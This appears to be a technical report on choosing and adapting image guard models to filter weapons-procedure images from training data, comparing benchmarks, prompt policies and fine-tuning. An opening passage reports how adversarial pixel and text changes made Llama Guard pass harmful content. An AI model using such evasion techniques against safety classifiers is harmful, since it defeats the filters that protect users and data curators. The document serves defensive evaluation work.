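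An experiment on attacks gives more direct evidence that the text matters most. Chi and colleagues took 100 harmful conversations and altered the pixels of their images to push the model towards answering "safe". When the model classified user messages, changes of at most 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale raised the share of harmful messages that passed from 21% to 70%. When it classified replies, the share of harmful replies that passed rose only from 6% to 27%, even with no limit on the pixel changes.

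The model still caught 73% of the harmful replies whatever the researchers did to the picture. Changing the text had a much larger effect. In a separate set of 100 text-only conversations, adding an adversarial string to the reply raised the share that passed from 16% to 75%. Chi and colleagues conclude that the model judges a reply mainly by its text. This makes it harder to fool through a user's image, but a curator needs a model that relies mainly on the image.

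Meta's model card describes Llama Guard 3 Vision as "not meant to be used as an image safety classifier". The copy of the card in Microsoft's Azure catalogue comes with an example in which the input is a picture and a request to check whether anything in it is unsafe. The model is meant to judge the user's message, and a request for a safety check is harmless. The example therefore doesn't show a supported way to classify images, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

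### Results on images alone

Helff and colleagues tested LlavaGuard and several other models on their 824 held-out samples. The samples cover all of LlavaGuard's categories and are balanced between safe and unsafe images.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91.39% | 87.97% | 90.84% |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 86.67% | 87.89% | 88.70% |
| GPT-4o | 55.99% | 81.05% | 72.92% |
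| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.17% | 75.00% | 60.81% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 4.23% | 90.00% | 52.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.56% | 100% | 50.28% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision's recall of 0.56% is consistent with finding two of 360 unsafe images. Its precision is perfect only because it flagged almost nothing. A curator who used it this way would keep nearly the whole dataset and might wrongly conclude that the data was clean.

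The two LLaVA-OneVision rows show the base models before safety training. Fine-tuning on fewer than 5,000 samples raised the smaller model's recall from about 4% to 87% and put it well ahead of GPT-4o. The right examples evidently matter more here than model size. According to Helff and colleagues, the base model could describe the pictures but largely ignored the policy when rating them.

However, LlavaGuard had an advantage on this test because the test images came from the same collection as its training images and were labeled under the same policy. Its precision and recall correspond to an F1 of about 0.90, but *SingGuard* reports an F1 of only 0.58 for LlavaGuard on UnsafeBench, a set of real and AI-generated images from other researchers. UnsafeBench's different definition of "unsafe" may explain part of the drop, but a curator with a new category will also have a definition that differs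 from LlavaGuard's.

LlavaGuard also makes more mistakes on borderline images. The 7-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 93.9% on clear cases and 87.8% on borderline ones. Helff and colleagues consider this gap small, but it could matter for a weapons filter because many technical diagrams would be borderline cases.

Results for Llama Guard 4 on images alone vary widely. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 3.9% on images from LlavaGuard's dataset and 18.3% on UnsafeBench, while *SingGuard* reports 48.5% for the same model on UnsafeBench. The most likely explanation is that the prompts differed, since Llama Guard 4 expects a conversation and each team had to decide how to present an image without one. UnsafeBench also contains AI-generated images, which Meta says the model doesn't support. Published scores for Llama Guard 4 are therefore not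 reliable enough to use without testing the exact prompt planned for the filter.

### SingGuard's test of weapon images

*SingGuard* compares many models on six image-only sets, one of which is about weapons. The table gives F1 scores for that set and two others.

| Model | Weapons | Sexual images | Hateful memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0025 | 0.8284 | 0.6498 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.6634 | 0.8491 | 0.6743 |
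| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.7627 | 0.7271 | 0.8209 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general VLM) | 0.8359 | 0.7987 | 0.8056 |
| GPT-5.1 (general VLM) | 0.8675 | 0.8634 | 0.8779 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.9162 | 0.8731 | 0.6587 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.9717 | 0.9189 | 0.8571 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.9765 | 0.9188 | 0.8504 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision detected almost none of the weapons but did much better on sexual images, so it can use image content in at least some cases. Its policy may explain the difference. The sexual content category covers anything that contains erotica, while a photograph of a pistol breaks neither of the weapons rules. If the model was following its policy, many of the results counted as errors in the weapons column were correct under that policy.

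The apparently large improvement in Llama Guard 4's score, to 0.6634, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test images contained weapons. If half of them did, a program that flagged every image would score 0.667.

LlavaGuard's F1 of 0.9162 is more informative, because even with perfect precision it requires a recall of at least about 0.85. LlavaGuard must therefore have flagged most of the weapon images. This is odd, because its default policy allows legal weapons that appear without violent intent. Perhaps the test images were mostly violent, *SingGuard* gave the model a stricter policy, or LlavaGuard flagged weapons that its policy allows.

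LlavaGuard behaved differently when Helff and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million labelled images. It placed about 36,000 of them in category O6, largely because ImageNet has classes for rifles, assault rifles and tanks, but rated only 11,000 of those as unsafe. O6 also covers alcohol and drugs, so the figures don't give an exact rate for weapons. But they suggest that under its default policy LlavaGuard rates many pictures of weapons as safe, and that its score on *SingGuard*'s test is a poor guide to how much of a real dataset it would flag.

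ImageNet has no official safety labels, so the researchers checked examples by hand instead of measuring accuracy. The untrained base model flagged 23,000 images and LlavaGuard flagged 20,000, but the base model caught only 22% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a guard model removed the right images.

### What the weapons test measures

*SingGuard* describes its weapons set as "weapon detection" derived from Open Images, a large public collection in which annotators drew boxes around objects and named them. *Orientation Aware Weapons Detection In Visual Data* (2021) counts 650 weapon images in version 5 of the collection, all with these labeled boxes.

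A bounding box records which object is in a picture and where, but not whether the picture explains how to make it. The simplest way to turn these annotations into a safety test is to label every image with a weapon box unsafe and the rest safe. *SingGuard* doesn't explain how its developers chose the images, but any test that takes its labels from these boxes rewards a model for noticing weapons. A museum photograph of a weapon would be labelled unsafe, while an assembly drawing with no recognisable weapon would probably have no box and be labelled safe.

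*SingGuard* also lists OD-WeaponDetection among its image sources. The dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja describes one part of it as 5,859 images with labels for knives, pistols, smartphones, purses, banknotes and cards. The aim is to distinguish weapons from harmless objects that people hold in a similar way. This is useful for security cameras and harder than spotting a pistol on a plain background, but it is still a test of object recognition.

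The general VLMs Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.1 both beat the specialised guard models Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 on weapons, which fits this reading. Recognising common objects is one of the main things a VLM learns from captioned pictures, so a model can score well with little understanding of how weapons are made.

SingGuard's lead over the other models probably also comes partly from its training data. Its roughly 600,000 multimodal samples include pictures of weapons. Where a dataset appears in both training and testing, the developers used separate portions for each, so the model isn't tested on images it has already seen. But it may still have trained on very similar pictures, an advantage it wouldn't have with a new kind of technical drawing.

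SingGuard's taxonomy has a category for making weapons, and its developers built a benchmark that covers the whole taxonomy. The image part contains 10,697 unsafe images and 29,966 harmless ones, many of them on sensitive subjects. SingGuard-4B reached an F1 of 0.876 on it, compared with 0.601 for Llama Guard 4. These scores combine all categories, including sexual content, violence and animal abuse, with no separate figure for weapon manufacturing. A model could therefore miss every image showing how to make a weapon and still score well overall.

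### Recognising an object and recognising instructions

A furniture example shows how much the two abilities can differ. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 images contains 100 photographs of stools, 10 pages of stool-assembly instructions and 890 unrelated pictures. Eight of the instruction pages show a recognisable stool, and the other two show only a screw going into a joint.

A perfect stool detector would flag the 100 photographs and the eight pages with a recognisable stool. It would score an F1 of 1 on a test of whether an image contains a stool. As a filter for assembly instructions, it would have a recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.07, since eight of the 108 flagged images would be instructions. Better object recognition couldn't improve these figures because the detector already makes no mistakes about stools. For the same reason, SingGuard-4B's higher weapons score doesn't show that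 it would recognise weapons procedures better than LlavaGuard.

To separate the instruction pages from the photographs, a model has to use other information, such as arrows, numbered steps and part labels, and some of this requires combining text with a drawing. The closest test in *SingGuard*'s comparison is the set of hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on both picture and text. LlavaGuard scored only 0.6587 there, far below its result on weapons. The comparison is loose because memes also require social knowledge that diagrams don't, but the low score is a reason to doubt that LlavaGuard's performance on weapon photographs would carry over to annotated drawings.

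Zhu and colleagues criticise guard models that judge a video frame by frame, because these can miss harm that lies in a sequence of actions. A tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, for example, may contain no single frame that breaks a rule. LlavaGuard, like ShieldGemma 2, judges one image at a time, so it can recognise a sequence only when a single image shows several steps. Zhu and colleagues trained their own model on whole videos, but they report no separate score for tutorials. Several of their video tests concern crime or violence, where a single frame may be enough to show the harm.

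The results on images alone still favour LlavaGuard over either version of Llama Guard as a starting point for a weapons filter. LlavaGuard's base model may already be able to tell an assembly drawing from a photograph, since Helff and colleagues found that its main weakness was ignoring the policy. LlavaGuard's default policy never says that this difference matters, so a low detection rate under it could reflect the missing rule as much as any failure to understand the image.

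## Adding a weapons-procedure category through the prompt

A curator can add a rule about weapons procedures to a guard model's prompt in a few minutes, without retraining the model. The rule helps only if the model applies it. LlavaGuard's developers trained it to switch existing categories off, and it does this well, but their tests don't cover adding a category. Most other guard models' verdicts barely change when someone changes the rules for an image. A few newer models do much better, but even the best misses many images when the rule is new to it.

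### Whether LlavaGuard can take a new category

Helff and colleagues describe LlavaGuard's taxonomy as a default that users can adapt, including by "extending or removing" categories. But *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, in its comparison of guard models, lists LlavaGuard as allowing adjustable rules within a fixed taxonomy, with "no new categories/entries".

LlavaGuard's taxonomy is extendable in the sense that its policy is ordinary text, so a user can write in a tenth category and add its name to the list of permitted answers at the end of the prompt. But the trained model might not apply the new category, and neither paper reports an experiment that adds one.

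The training data gives some idea of what to expect. Helff and colleagues altered the policy in two ways:

- For a policy exception, they took an image that breaks the default policy and declared the category it breaks "non-violating". The correct rating changes from unsafe to safe.
- For other samples, they declared up to three categories non-violating but kept the one that the image breaks. The correct rating stays the same.

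Both changes loosen the policy, so neither turns a safe rating into an unsafe one. A new rule about weapons procedures has to do this. If LlavaGuard rates an assembly drawing safe under its default policy, adding a sentence it was never trained on must change that rating to unsafe.

The altered policies also disable whole categories with an explicit declaration, and a model could learn to rely on that declaration without weighing the detailed rules. The training explanations may encourage this, since every explanation for a policy exception includes the same statement that the policy doesn't treat the category as a violation. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators worked largely from the default policy and encourage others to collect labels under other policies.

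The evidence therefore favours the more pessimistic description, but doesn't settle the matter. A curator who wants to try LlavaGuard anyway could add the new rule to category O6 instead of creating a tenth category. According to both papers, users can edit the rules within a category, and O6 already bars content about producing illegal substances, so a rule about making weapons could use similar wording. But O6 flags would then mix weapons procedures with drugs, alcohol and violent pictures of guns, and someone would have to separate them afterwards.

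### Two scores that reward answering "safe"

Helff and colleagues measure LlavaGuard's flexibility with the policy exception rate (PER), which is the share of policy exceptions that a model rates correctly. The correct rating for a policy exception is always "safe", so a model that never flags anything gets a perfect PER. To allow for this, they combine PER with balanced accuracy in a policy exception score (PES), the harmonic mean of the two:

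PES = 2 × PER × accuracy / (PER + accuracy)

The correction is weak. A model that answers "safe" to everything has a PER of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it gets every safe image right and every unsafe image wrong. Its PES is 2 × 100 × 50 / 150, or 66.7, which looks respectable even though the model never flags an unsafe image.

Llama Guard 3 Vision came very close to this. It flagged so few images that its balanced accuracy was 50.28%, and with a PER of 100% its PES is 2 × 100 × 50.28 / 150.28, or 66.9, which is the score Helff and colleagues report. They don't list PER separately, but it can be calculated from balanced accuracy and PES, as in the last column here.

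| Model | Balanced accuracy | PES | Implied PER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 90.84% | 89.85% | 89% |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 88.70% | 87.10% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 72.92% | 77.29% | 82% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 52.00% | 68.07% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.28% | 66.92% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.81% | 66.03% | 72% |
| ImageGuard | 70.98% | 27.00% | 17% |

In this test, LLaVA-OneVision-7B detected 29% of the unsafe images and Llama Guard 3 Vision detected less than 1%, yet Llama Guard has the higher PES. A model can get a PES in the high sixties by following the policy fairly well or by ignoring both the policy and the image.

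LlavaGuard's result is much more convincing, because it flags most unsafe images under the default policy and accepts most of them when the policy allows them. ImageGuard, an image safety classifier from another group, caught 83% of unsafe images but kept flagging them after the policy permitted them. Its accuracy hardly changed when Helff and colleagues replaced their policy with ImageGuard's own, so it seems to apply the rules it learned in training whatever the prompt contains.

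For a weapons filter, the main limit of PER is that it measures only whether a model can stop flagging a category when told to. LlavaGuard scores 89% on this, but PER doesn't measure whether it can start flagging a new category.

### SafeEditBench tests stricter rules as well as looser ones

SafeEditBench, the benchmark in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, is more relevant to the curator's question. It pairs unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set with safe versions made with an image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled 62 of these pairs under five policies. The loosest, L1, allows every image, while the strictest, L5, forbids 59% of them, including ordinary pictures of people kissing. L5 therefore requires a model to flag images that most people would consider harmless and that LlavaGuard's default policy would allow.

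The benchmark's overall score combines the results under all five policies. LlavaGuard-7B scored 44.16, below the 48.68 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM with no special safety training. That comparison is a little unfair, since LlavaGuard's base model is older. QwenGuard-7B allows a fairer one because it is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on LlavaGuard's data. It scored only 32.76, so on this test the safety training made the model worse at following unfamiliar policies.

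Under L5, all 11 models in the main comparison scored below a program that flags every image. Such a program gets an F1 of about 74% when 59% of images are unsafe, while LlavaGuard-7B got 64.62% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 70.34%.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy classed a photograph of a gun in a museum exhibit as safe, but QwenGuard rated a picture of an antique revolver on display unsafe on the grounds that firearms violate the policy. This is a single example, but this kind of mistake would remove museum catalogues and history books from a curator's training data.

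SafeEditBench is small, so differences of two or three points mean little. Its policies differ mainly in which depictions they forbid, such as those of intimacy, self-harm or national symbols. It doesn't test whether a model can distinguish a picture of an object from instructions for making one.

### A paired score for rule changes

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, and a score that a model can't raise by always giving the same answer. The benchmark has 2,000 questions about 265 images, with an average of 7.55 different prompts per image. Almost every image is allowed under some of its prompts and forbidden under others.

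Each prompt contains seven policies, each for a different risk category such as nudity, violence, regulated goods or privacy. The image fails if it breaks any of them. The policies are modeled on real settings. For example, a policy for schools bans images of toy guns, while one for a news archive allows images of real guns and bans those of toy guns.

The policy shift score (PSS) works as follows:

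1. Group the questions that concern the same image and the same risk category.
2. Within each group, list every pair of questions whose correct answers differ.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly.
4. Take the share of correct pairs in each group, then average over all groups.

Suppose a group consists of the stool-assembly page under three policies. Policy A allows assembly drawings, while policies B and C forbid them. The correct answer under A differs from those under B and C, so the group has two pairs, A with B and A with C. A model that gets A and B right but C wrong has one of the two pairs correct and scores 0.5. A model that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe" gets neither pair right and scores 0. Tossing a coin for each question would score about 0.25.

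The table gives the average PSS and the F1 on each half of the benchmark. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on the 16 policies in the first half but not on the 12 in the second.

| Model | PSS (average) | F1, first 16 policies | F1, other 12 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6 | 29.2 | 9.9 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 4.0 | 62.5 | 39.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5 | 26.8 | 45.4 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 9.6 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
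| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 52.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.4 | 61.7 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 67.0 | 74.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 | 86.8 | 67.0 |

The first four guard models score far below a coin toss. This is possible only because they tend to give the same answer under both policies, so one of the two answers must be wrong. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 hardly respond to the policy here. ShieldGemma 2's developers intended users to change its policy, and SafeGuard-VL's developers trained it to follow new ones, so a developer's description of a model as adaptive is not good evidence that it is.

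Song and colleagues didn't include LlavaGuard in their comparison. The most closely related model they tested is QwenGuard, and its result of 9.6 is another reason to doubt that LlavaGuard would apply a new weapons rule reliably.

The large general models do better than most of the guard models, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger general models since. Reasoning before answering also helps general models. Qwen3.5-35B's PSS rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first.

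PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best PSS by a wide margin, partly because its developers trained it on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. However, its F1 fell from 86.8 on the policies it was trained on to 67.0 on the others. Combined with its accuracy on each half, this implies that recall fell from about 90% to about 61%. A weapons-procedure rule would also be new to the model, so the lower figure is the better guide. A filter with that recall would leave roughly four in ten of the target images in the dataset. Gemini 3 Flash had a similar recall on the 12 policies but raised far fewer false alarms.

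One of those policies tests whether models apply the rule they are given. It imitates a bank's identity check and forbids every image that does not contain an identity document or bank card, so an ordinary landscape is a violation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 4.7% of the questions in this category correctly, presumably because it kept treating harmless pictures as safe. Technical drawings also look harmless, so a model that makes the same mistake could let them through even if the rule clearly forbids them.

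PolicyShiftBench doesn't test weapons procedures directly. It records whether an image contains a real modern weapon, an everyday tool used as a weapon, or a toy one. Its closest category to technical drawings covers product sketches and blueprints, which one policy forbids to protect a manufacturer's designs. None of this requires a model to decide whether a drawing teaches someone to make what it shows. The test also uses seven policies at once, so a curator who needs only one rule could reasonably expect somewhat better results.

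### SingGuard's test of added rules

*SingGuard* includes the closest match to the curator's plan, a test in which the developers added new rules to the prompt. The test has 2,000 examples in four equal groups. In two groups, the new rules don't change the correct verdict. In the third, they change it from unsafe to safe, and in the fourth, from safe to unsafe. The prompts also contain one or two new rules unrelated to the content, so a model can't succeed by flagging content whenever it sees an unfamiliar rule.

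SingGuard answered 74.15% of these correctly, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM. Half of the examples are unsafe and half are safe, so guessing would get about 50%. SingGuard follows new rules noticeably better than the general model but still gets about a quarter of the cases wrong. Because the comparison is between two different models, the improvement the paper reports doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

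The average covers all four groups, so good results on the two where the verdict stays the same could offset bad results on the one where safe content becomes unsafe. The curator cares most about that last group.

### Models that take the rule as an input

LlavaGuard and Llama Guard have a default policy that users can edit. Several newer guard models instead take the rule as an input with each image. These models differ in how detailed the rule can be and how they check images against it.

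**SingGuard checks content against each rule the user supplies.** A rule can be a short name or a full description with scope and exceptions. In its slow mode, the model describes the content, then marks each rule as "hit", "not-hit" or "not-applicable" and gives evidence for each mark. It ends with a verdict and the title of the rule that the content breaks. If no rule covers a risk, the model may rate the content safe, so a curator can supply only the weapons rule and avoid flags for nudity or hate.

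SingGuard's fast mode gives a verdict immediately, without the rule-by-rule check used in its slow mode. The slow mode improved results very little on ordinary image tests, but those tests used familiar categories. SingGuard's developers recommend the slow mode when the rules have changed, because the first verdict may reflect what the model learned in training rather than the new rules. A curator adding a new category should probably start with the slow mode and switch to the fast mode only if the two give nearly the same verdicts.

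**Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question.** Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a 3-billion-parameter guard model whose input has three parts: an instruction on how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to check. The model compares how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" as its next word and turns the two values into a score between 0 and 1:

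score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

By default, a score of at least 0.5 counts as "yes". If the value for "yes" is 1 and for "no" is 2, the score is 0.27, so the image would stay in the dataset. A curator who would rather remove too much than too little could lower the threshold to 0.2, which would flag the image.

Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test of unfamiliar categories, far higher than any result above, but the test contained only text. A language model created the test by rewriting harmless passages into pairs, with one version fitting the category being tested and the other fitting a neighbouring category. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which accepts only text, got the highest score of the models compared, at 94.1%. The test's two weapons categories also separate conventional weapons from weapons of mass destruction, but don't separate instructions from descriptions.

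On images, *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 83.8% over three benchmarks, including LlavaGuard's. This shows that the model can recognise unsafe images, but the benchmarks use standard safety categories, so they don't test whether it can apply a new rule. The developers had no practical way to rewrite images as they rewrote text, and they drew their image questions from a fixed list of 14 topics covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. Shieldstral's flexibility with text may therefore not extend to images.

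**Nemotron 3.5 accepts a custom policy alongside the conversation.** NVIDIA's model always expects a text prompt, so a curator has to supply a neutral one with each image. In the *Shieldstral* comparison, the researchers turned on Nemotron's reasoning for custom categories and left it off for the built-in ones. They found the model less effective on image-only tests, which they attribute to its focus on conversations. It seems a weaker choice for filtering a dataset than its custom-policy feature would suggest.

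### A prompt for furniture assembly

Whichever model a curator chooses, the rule has to be specific enough to apply. The published policies' tests of helpfulness and purpose are hard to apply to an image alone, so a better rule relies on what is visible in it.

The following prompt expands the earlier rule about furniture assembly:

```
F1: Furniture assembly.

Scope: Images of furniture or furniture parts. Judge only what
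the image shows, not who made it or why.

Should not:
- Show a step of assembly. Signs of a step are numbered panels,
  an arrow moving a part into place, the same part before and
  after joining, or parts drawn in line with where they fit.
- Name the parts and give their number or size.

Can:
- Show finished furniture, or loose parts without names or numbers.
- Name the parts without giving numbers, sizes or steps.
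- Show only how to use, clean or move a finished item, even in steps.
```

The scope specifies which images the rule covers and that the model should ignore their source, so a drawing gets the same verdict whether it comes from a joinery textbook or a flat-pack manual.

The "should not" list describes visible signs. "Numbered panels" is much easier to check than "instructional content", and it covers wordless drawings, which a model might not classify as instructions. The second rule deals with parts lists, which contain no steps but identify what to buy.

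The exceptions depend on an image's content rather than its purpose. The first two allow photographs and simple labelled diagrams. The last is included because a leaflet on opening a folding chair also has arrows and numbered panels, and without the exception the model would have to treat it as an assembly sheet.

For LlavaGuard, the curator would also need to add "F1: Furniture assembly" to the list of categories the model may choose from. Otherwise the model would have no permitted way to report that category. SingGuard can take the prompt as its only rule. Shieldstral takes a question, so the curator would have to shorten the prompt to something like "Does this image show how to assemble furniture?" and lose most of the detail.

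### Splitting the rule into separate questions

With a long prompt, the model must identify what is in the image and work out what the policy requires at the same time. PolicyShiftBench separated these steps when producing the correct answers for its test. It asked three VLMs a series of factual questions about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or came from a news report, and took the majority answer to each. A short program then applied each policy to the resulting facts, which the paper calls attributes.

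A curator could build a filter in the same way. The furniture rule needs five attributes, each with a yes-or-no question:

- **Subject:** Does the image show furniture or furniture parts?
- **Steps:** Does it show ordered steps, or any other sign of how parts fit together?
- **Quantities:** Does it give the number or size of any part?
- **Names:** Does it name or label the parts?
- **Use only:** Do the steps show only how to use, clean or move a finished item?

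An explicit rule then combines the answers:

> Remove the image if SUBJECT and not USE ONLY and (STEPS or (QUANTITIES and NAMES)).

The table applies the rule to six images, assuming that the model answers every question correctly.

| Image | Subject | Steps | Quantities | Names | Use only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a finished stool | Yes | No | No | No | No | Keep |
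| Stool diagram with named parts | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Keep |
| Parts list with 4 legs and 8 screws | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Remove |
| Wordless assembly sheet | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Remove |
| Leaflet on opening a folding chair | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Keep |
| Illustrated bread recipe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |

If the curator stores the answers, they can change the policy later without running the model again. For instance, to remove labelled diagrams as well, they would replace the last part of the rule with "(STEPS or QUANTITIES or NAMES)" and recalculate. Because a program applies the rule, the verdict is also certain to change when the rule changes, which avoids the main weakness that PolicyShiftBench exposed in guard models.

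It also makes mistakes easier to trace than a single "safe" verdict does. If the filter keeps an assembly sheet, the stored answers show whether the model missed the steps, failed to recognise the furniture or mistook the sheet for a user guide.

The approach still needs a capable model, because a rule that requires several correct answers can fail if any one of them is wrong. To remove the wordless sheet, the model has to answer "yes" for subject, "yes" for steps and "no" for use only. If each answer is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the model gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Each extra condition joined by "and" therefore lowers recall. Adding alternatives with "or" increases the number of false alarms.

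Some evidence suggests that VLMs can handle questions like these. The three models that Song and colleagues used gave the same answer in 97.5% of 475,569 cases. But high agreement is unsurprising, because most images presumably lack most attributes, and models that usually answer "no" will usually agree. Agreement also doesn't show that the answers were correct.

A filter needs a rule for doubtful answers. Song and colleagues planned to treat an attribute as absent when their models couldn't settle on an answer, which is cautious for a benchmark but risky for a filter. A curator who mainly wants to avoid missing weapons procedures should count a doubtful "steps" as present and a doubtful "use only" as absent, so that uncertainty leads to removal or review.

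General VLMs suit this method better than LlavaGuard does, because LlavaGuard was trained to answer with a safety report. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* gives an example in which QwenGuard was asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph and responded by assessing whether the street scene was safe. A model like that can't be relied on to answer five factual questions. Shieldstral can answer yes-or-no questions, but only one at a time.

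A weapons version would keep the same structure but change the subjects and exceptions. The prompt can describe a document's form, such as ordered steps, quantities and named parts, without including hazardous technical content. Subject experts should still decide which combinations of these features matter, because a list of parts with quantities may help little in building one kind of weapon but resolve most of the difficulty in building another.

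The subject question is likely to cause the most trouble. Like the manual page that shows only a screw and a joint, a page from a weapons procedure may show nothing that identifies the finished object. The curator could drop the subject question, but the filter would then remove assembly drawings, recipes and laboratory exercises. As a compromise, the curator could remove images that pass the subject question and send those that show detailed steps for an unidentified object to a stronger model or a person for review.

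## Fine-tuning a guard model for procedural hazards

Guard models miss many violations of rules they weren't trained on, so a curator may want to fine-tune one on examples of weapons procedures. The training takes a few hours on a handful of GPUs. Finding suitable images, labelling them correctly and storing them safely are much harder.

### What training costs

LlavaGuard gives a useful baseline for the compute needed to fine-tune a guard model. Helff and colleagues had 4,571 training samples and repeated some of the unsafe ones to balance the safe and unsafe ratings, for a total of 5,592. They trained for three epochs on five A100 GPUs, and each run took less than four hours, or under 20 GPU-hours per model. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B on four A100s in two stages of about 1.7 hours and 41 minutes, or roughly 10 GPU-hours.

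Preparing the data took far more effort than training the model. For LlavaGuard, people searched the web for images in every category and rated each one by hand. For the text filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, generating synthetic training documents took about 22 times as much computation as training the classifier, and labeling web pages with a large language model took another seven times as much.

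Labelled data is therefore the main constraint. A curator with good examples can train several versions and keep the best one, but more GPU time won't make up for missing examples.

### Choosing a base model and an output

A recent general VLM is probably a better starting point than LlavaGuard, even though LlavaGuard already judges images against a policy. A filter for procedures has to read small labels and relate one panel to the next, and safety training can damage general abilities like these, as QwenGuard's results below show.

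The right model size depends on whether the filtering policy will change. PolicyShiftGuard's 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions had nearly the same F1 on the policies they were trained on (85.6 and 86.8), but on unfamiliar policies the smaller one scored 47.8 and the larger one 67.0. The smaller model may be enough for a curator who has settled on one policy, but the larger one is the better choice for a curator who expects to revise it.

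The curator also doesn't have to retrain every weight. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. *Shieldstral* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two text tests. LoRA had an F1 of 87.1% on the first and 84.4% on the second, while full fine-tuning had 87.8% and 83.9%. Since the scores were similar, the developers chose LoRA for its efficiency.

Short outputs seem to work best. PolicyShiftGuard outputs "false" for an allowed image, or "true" and a category number for a forbidden one. Song and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, but its average F1 after the first stage was 64.0, compared with 72.9 for short answers. A written explanation like LlavaGuard's helps a human reviewer, but a filter mostly needs a verdict, preferably with a score whose threshold the curator can adjust.

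### Classifiers that don't write text

A curator could also use a non-generative classifier, which outputs a label or a score instead of text. These are usually much smaller than VLMs. Helff and colleagues ran three existing ones on LlavaGuard's test set.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| First filter for sexual images | 50.40% |
| Second filter for sexual images | 51.20% |
| Q16 (general inappropriate content) | 69.70% |
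| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 88.70% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 90.84% |

The two filters for sexual images score close to 50% because they rate nearly all other images as safe. Q16 covers more kinds of harm and had the advantage of being trained on some of the test images, but it still did much worse than LlavaGuard.

However, Helff and colleagues tested all three classifiers without retraining them on LlavaGuard's data. Their comparison is a good reason not to use an existing filter for a new purpose, but it doesn't show how well a small classifier would do if trained on the right labels. For text, O'Brien and colleagues used a small non-generative classifier as the second stage of their filter, and the models they trained on the filtered data lost the targeted knowledge.

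A small image classifier might work for a single fixed rule. But it doesn't take a written policy as input, so the curator would have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier whenever the rule changed.

### How Shieldstral got 4.5 million image samples

Unsafe images are scarce in public datasets, and Shieldstral's developers needed a great many examples. For text, they had a language model rewrite harmless passages. It received a passage, a target category and a neighbouring category, and produced three things:

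- a harmful version that fits the target category but not its neighbour
- a question about the target category, to which the answer is "yes"
- a question about the neighbouring category, to which the answer is "no"

This produced about 4.4 million text samples. Adding them to the public data raised F1 on a validation set of unfamiliar written categories from 61.1% to 84.4%.

The method suits text because changing a few words can move a passage from one category to another while keeping it natural to read. A language model can't produce an unsafe photograph this way, and the developers found images difficult to modify at scale. A misplaced arrow or garbled label can also make an edited diagram meaningless.

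The developers therefore kept the images and varied the questions:

1. They combined the few available moderation datasets with general image-classification and object-detection datasets, which supplied a large stock of safe pictures.
2. They turned each dataset's labels into yes-or-no questions.
3. A language model wrote about 2,000 phrasings of these questions. Around 30% were reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?"
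4. They paired images with questions about closely related categories, so that the model had to learn which kind of harm a picture shows.
5. Another model scored each image with its question, and the developers dropped pairs that looked mislabelled. They applied a looser standard to violations, which were rare, than to safe examples.

The 4.5 million items are image-question pairs, so the number of distinct images may be much smaller. Adding questions about the same images can teach a model to distinguish violence from hate, but not to recognise a weapons procedure if none of the images shows one.

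Editing can also turn unsafe images into safe ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* edited LlavaGuard's training images the same way it edited SafeEditBench's test images. A model trained on the resulting pairs scored 49.43 on SafeEditBench, compared with 45.59 for one trained on the original images. The base model scored 48.68 before training, so the edited pairs did little more than prevent a loss. The method may still suit procedures, because removing the arrows and step numbers from an assembly sheet leaves a very similar image that should get the opposite verdict.

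### Positives and near misses for a procedure

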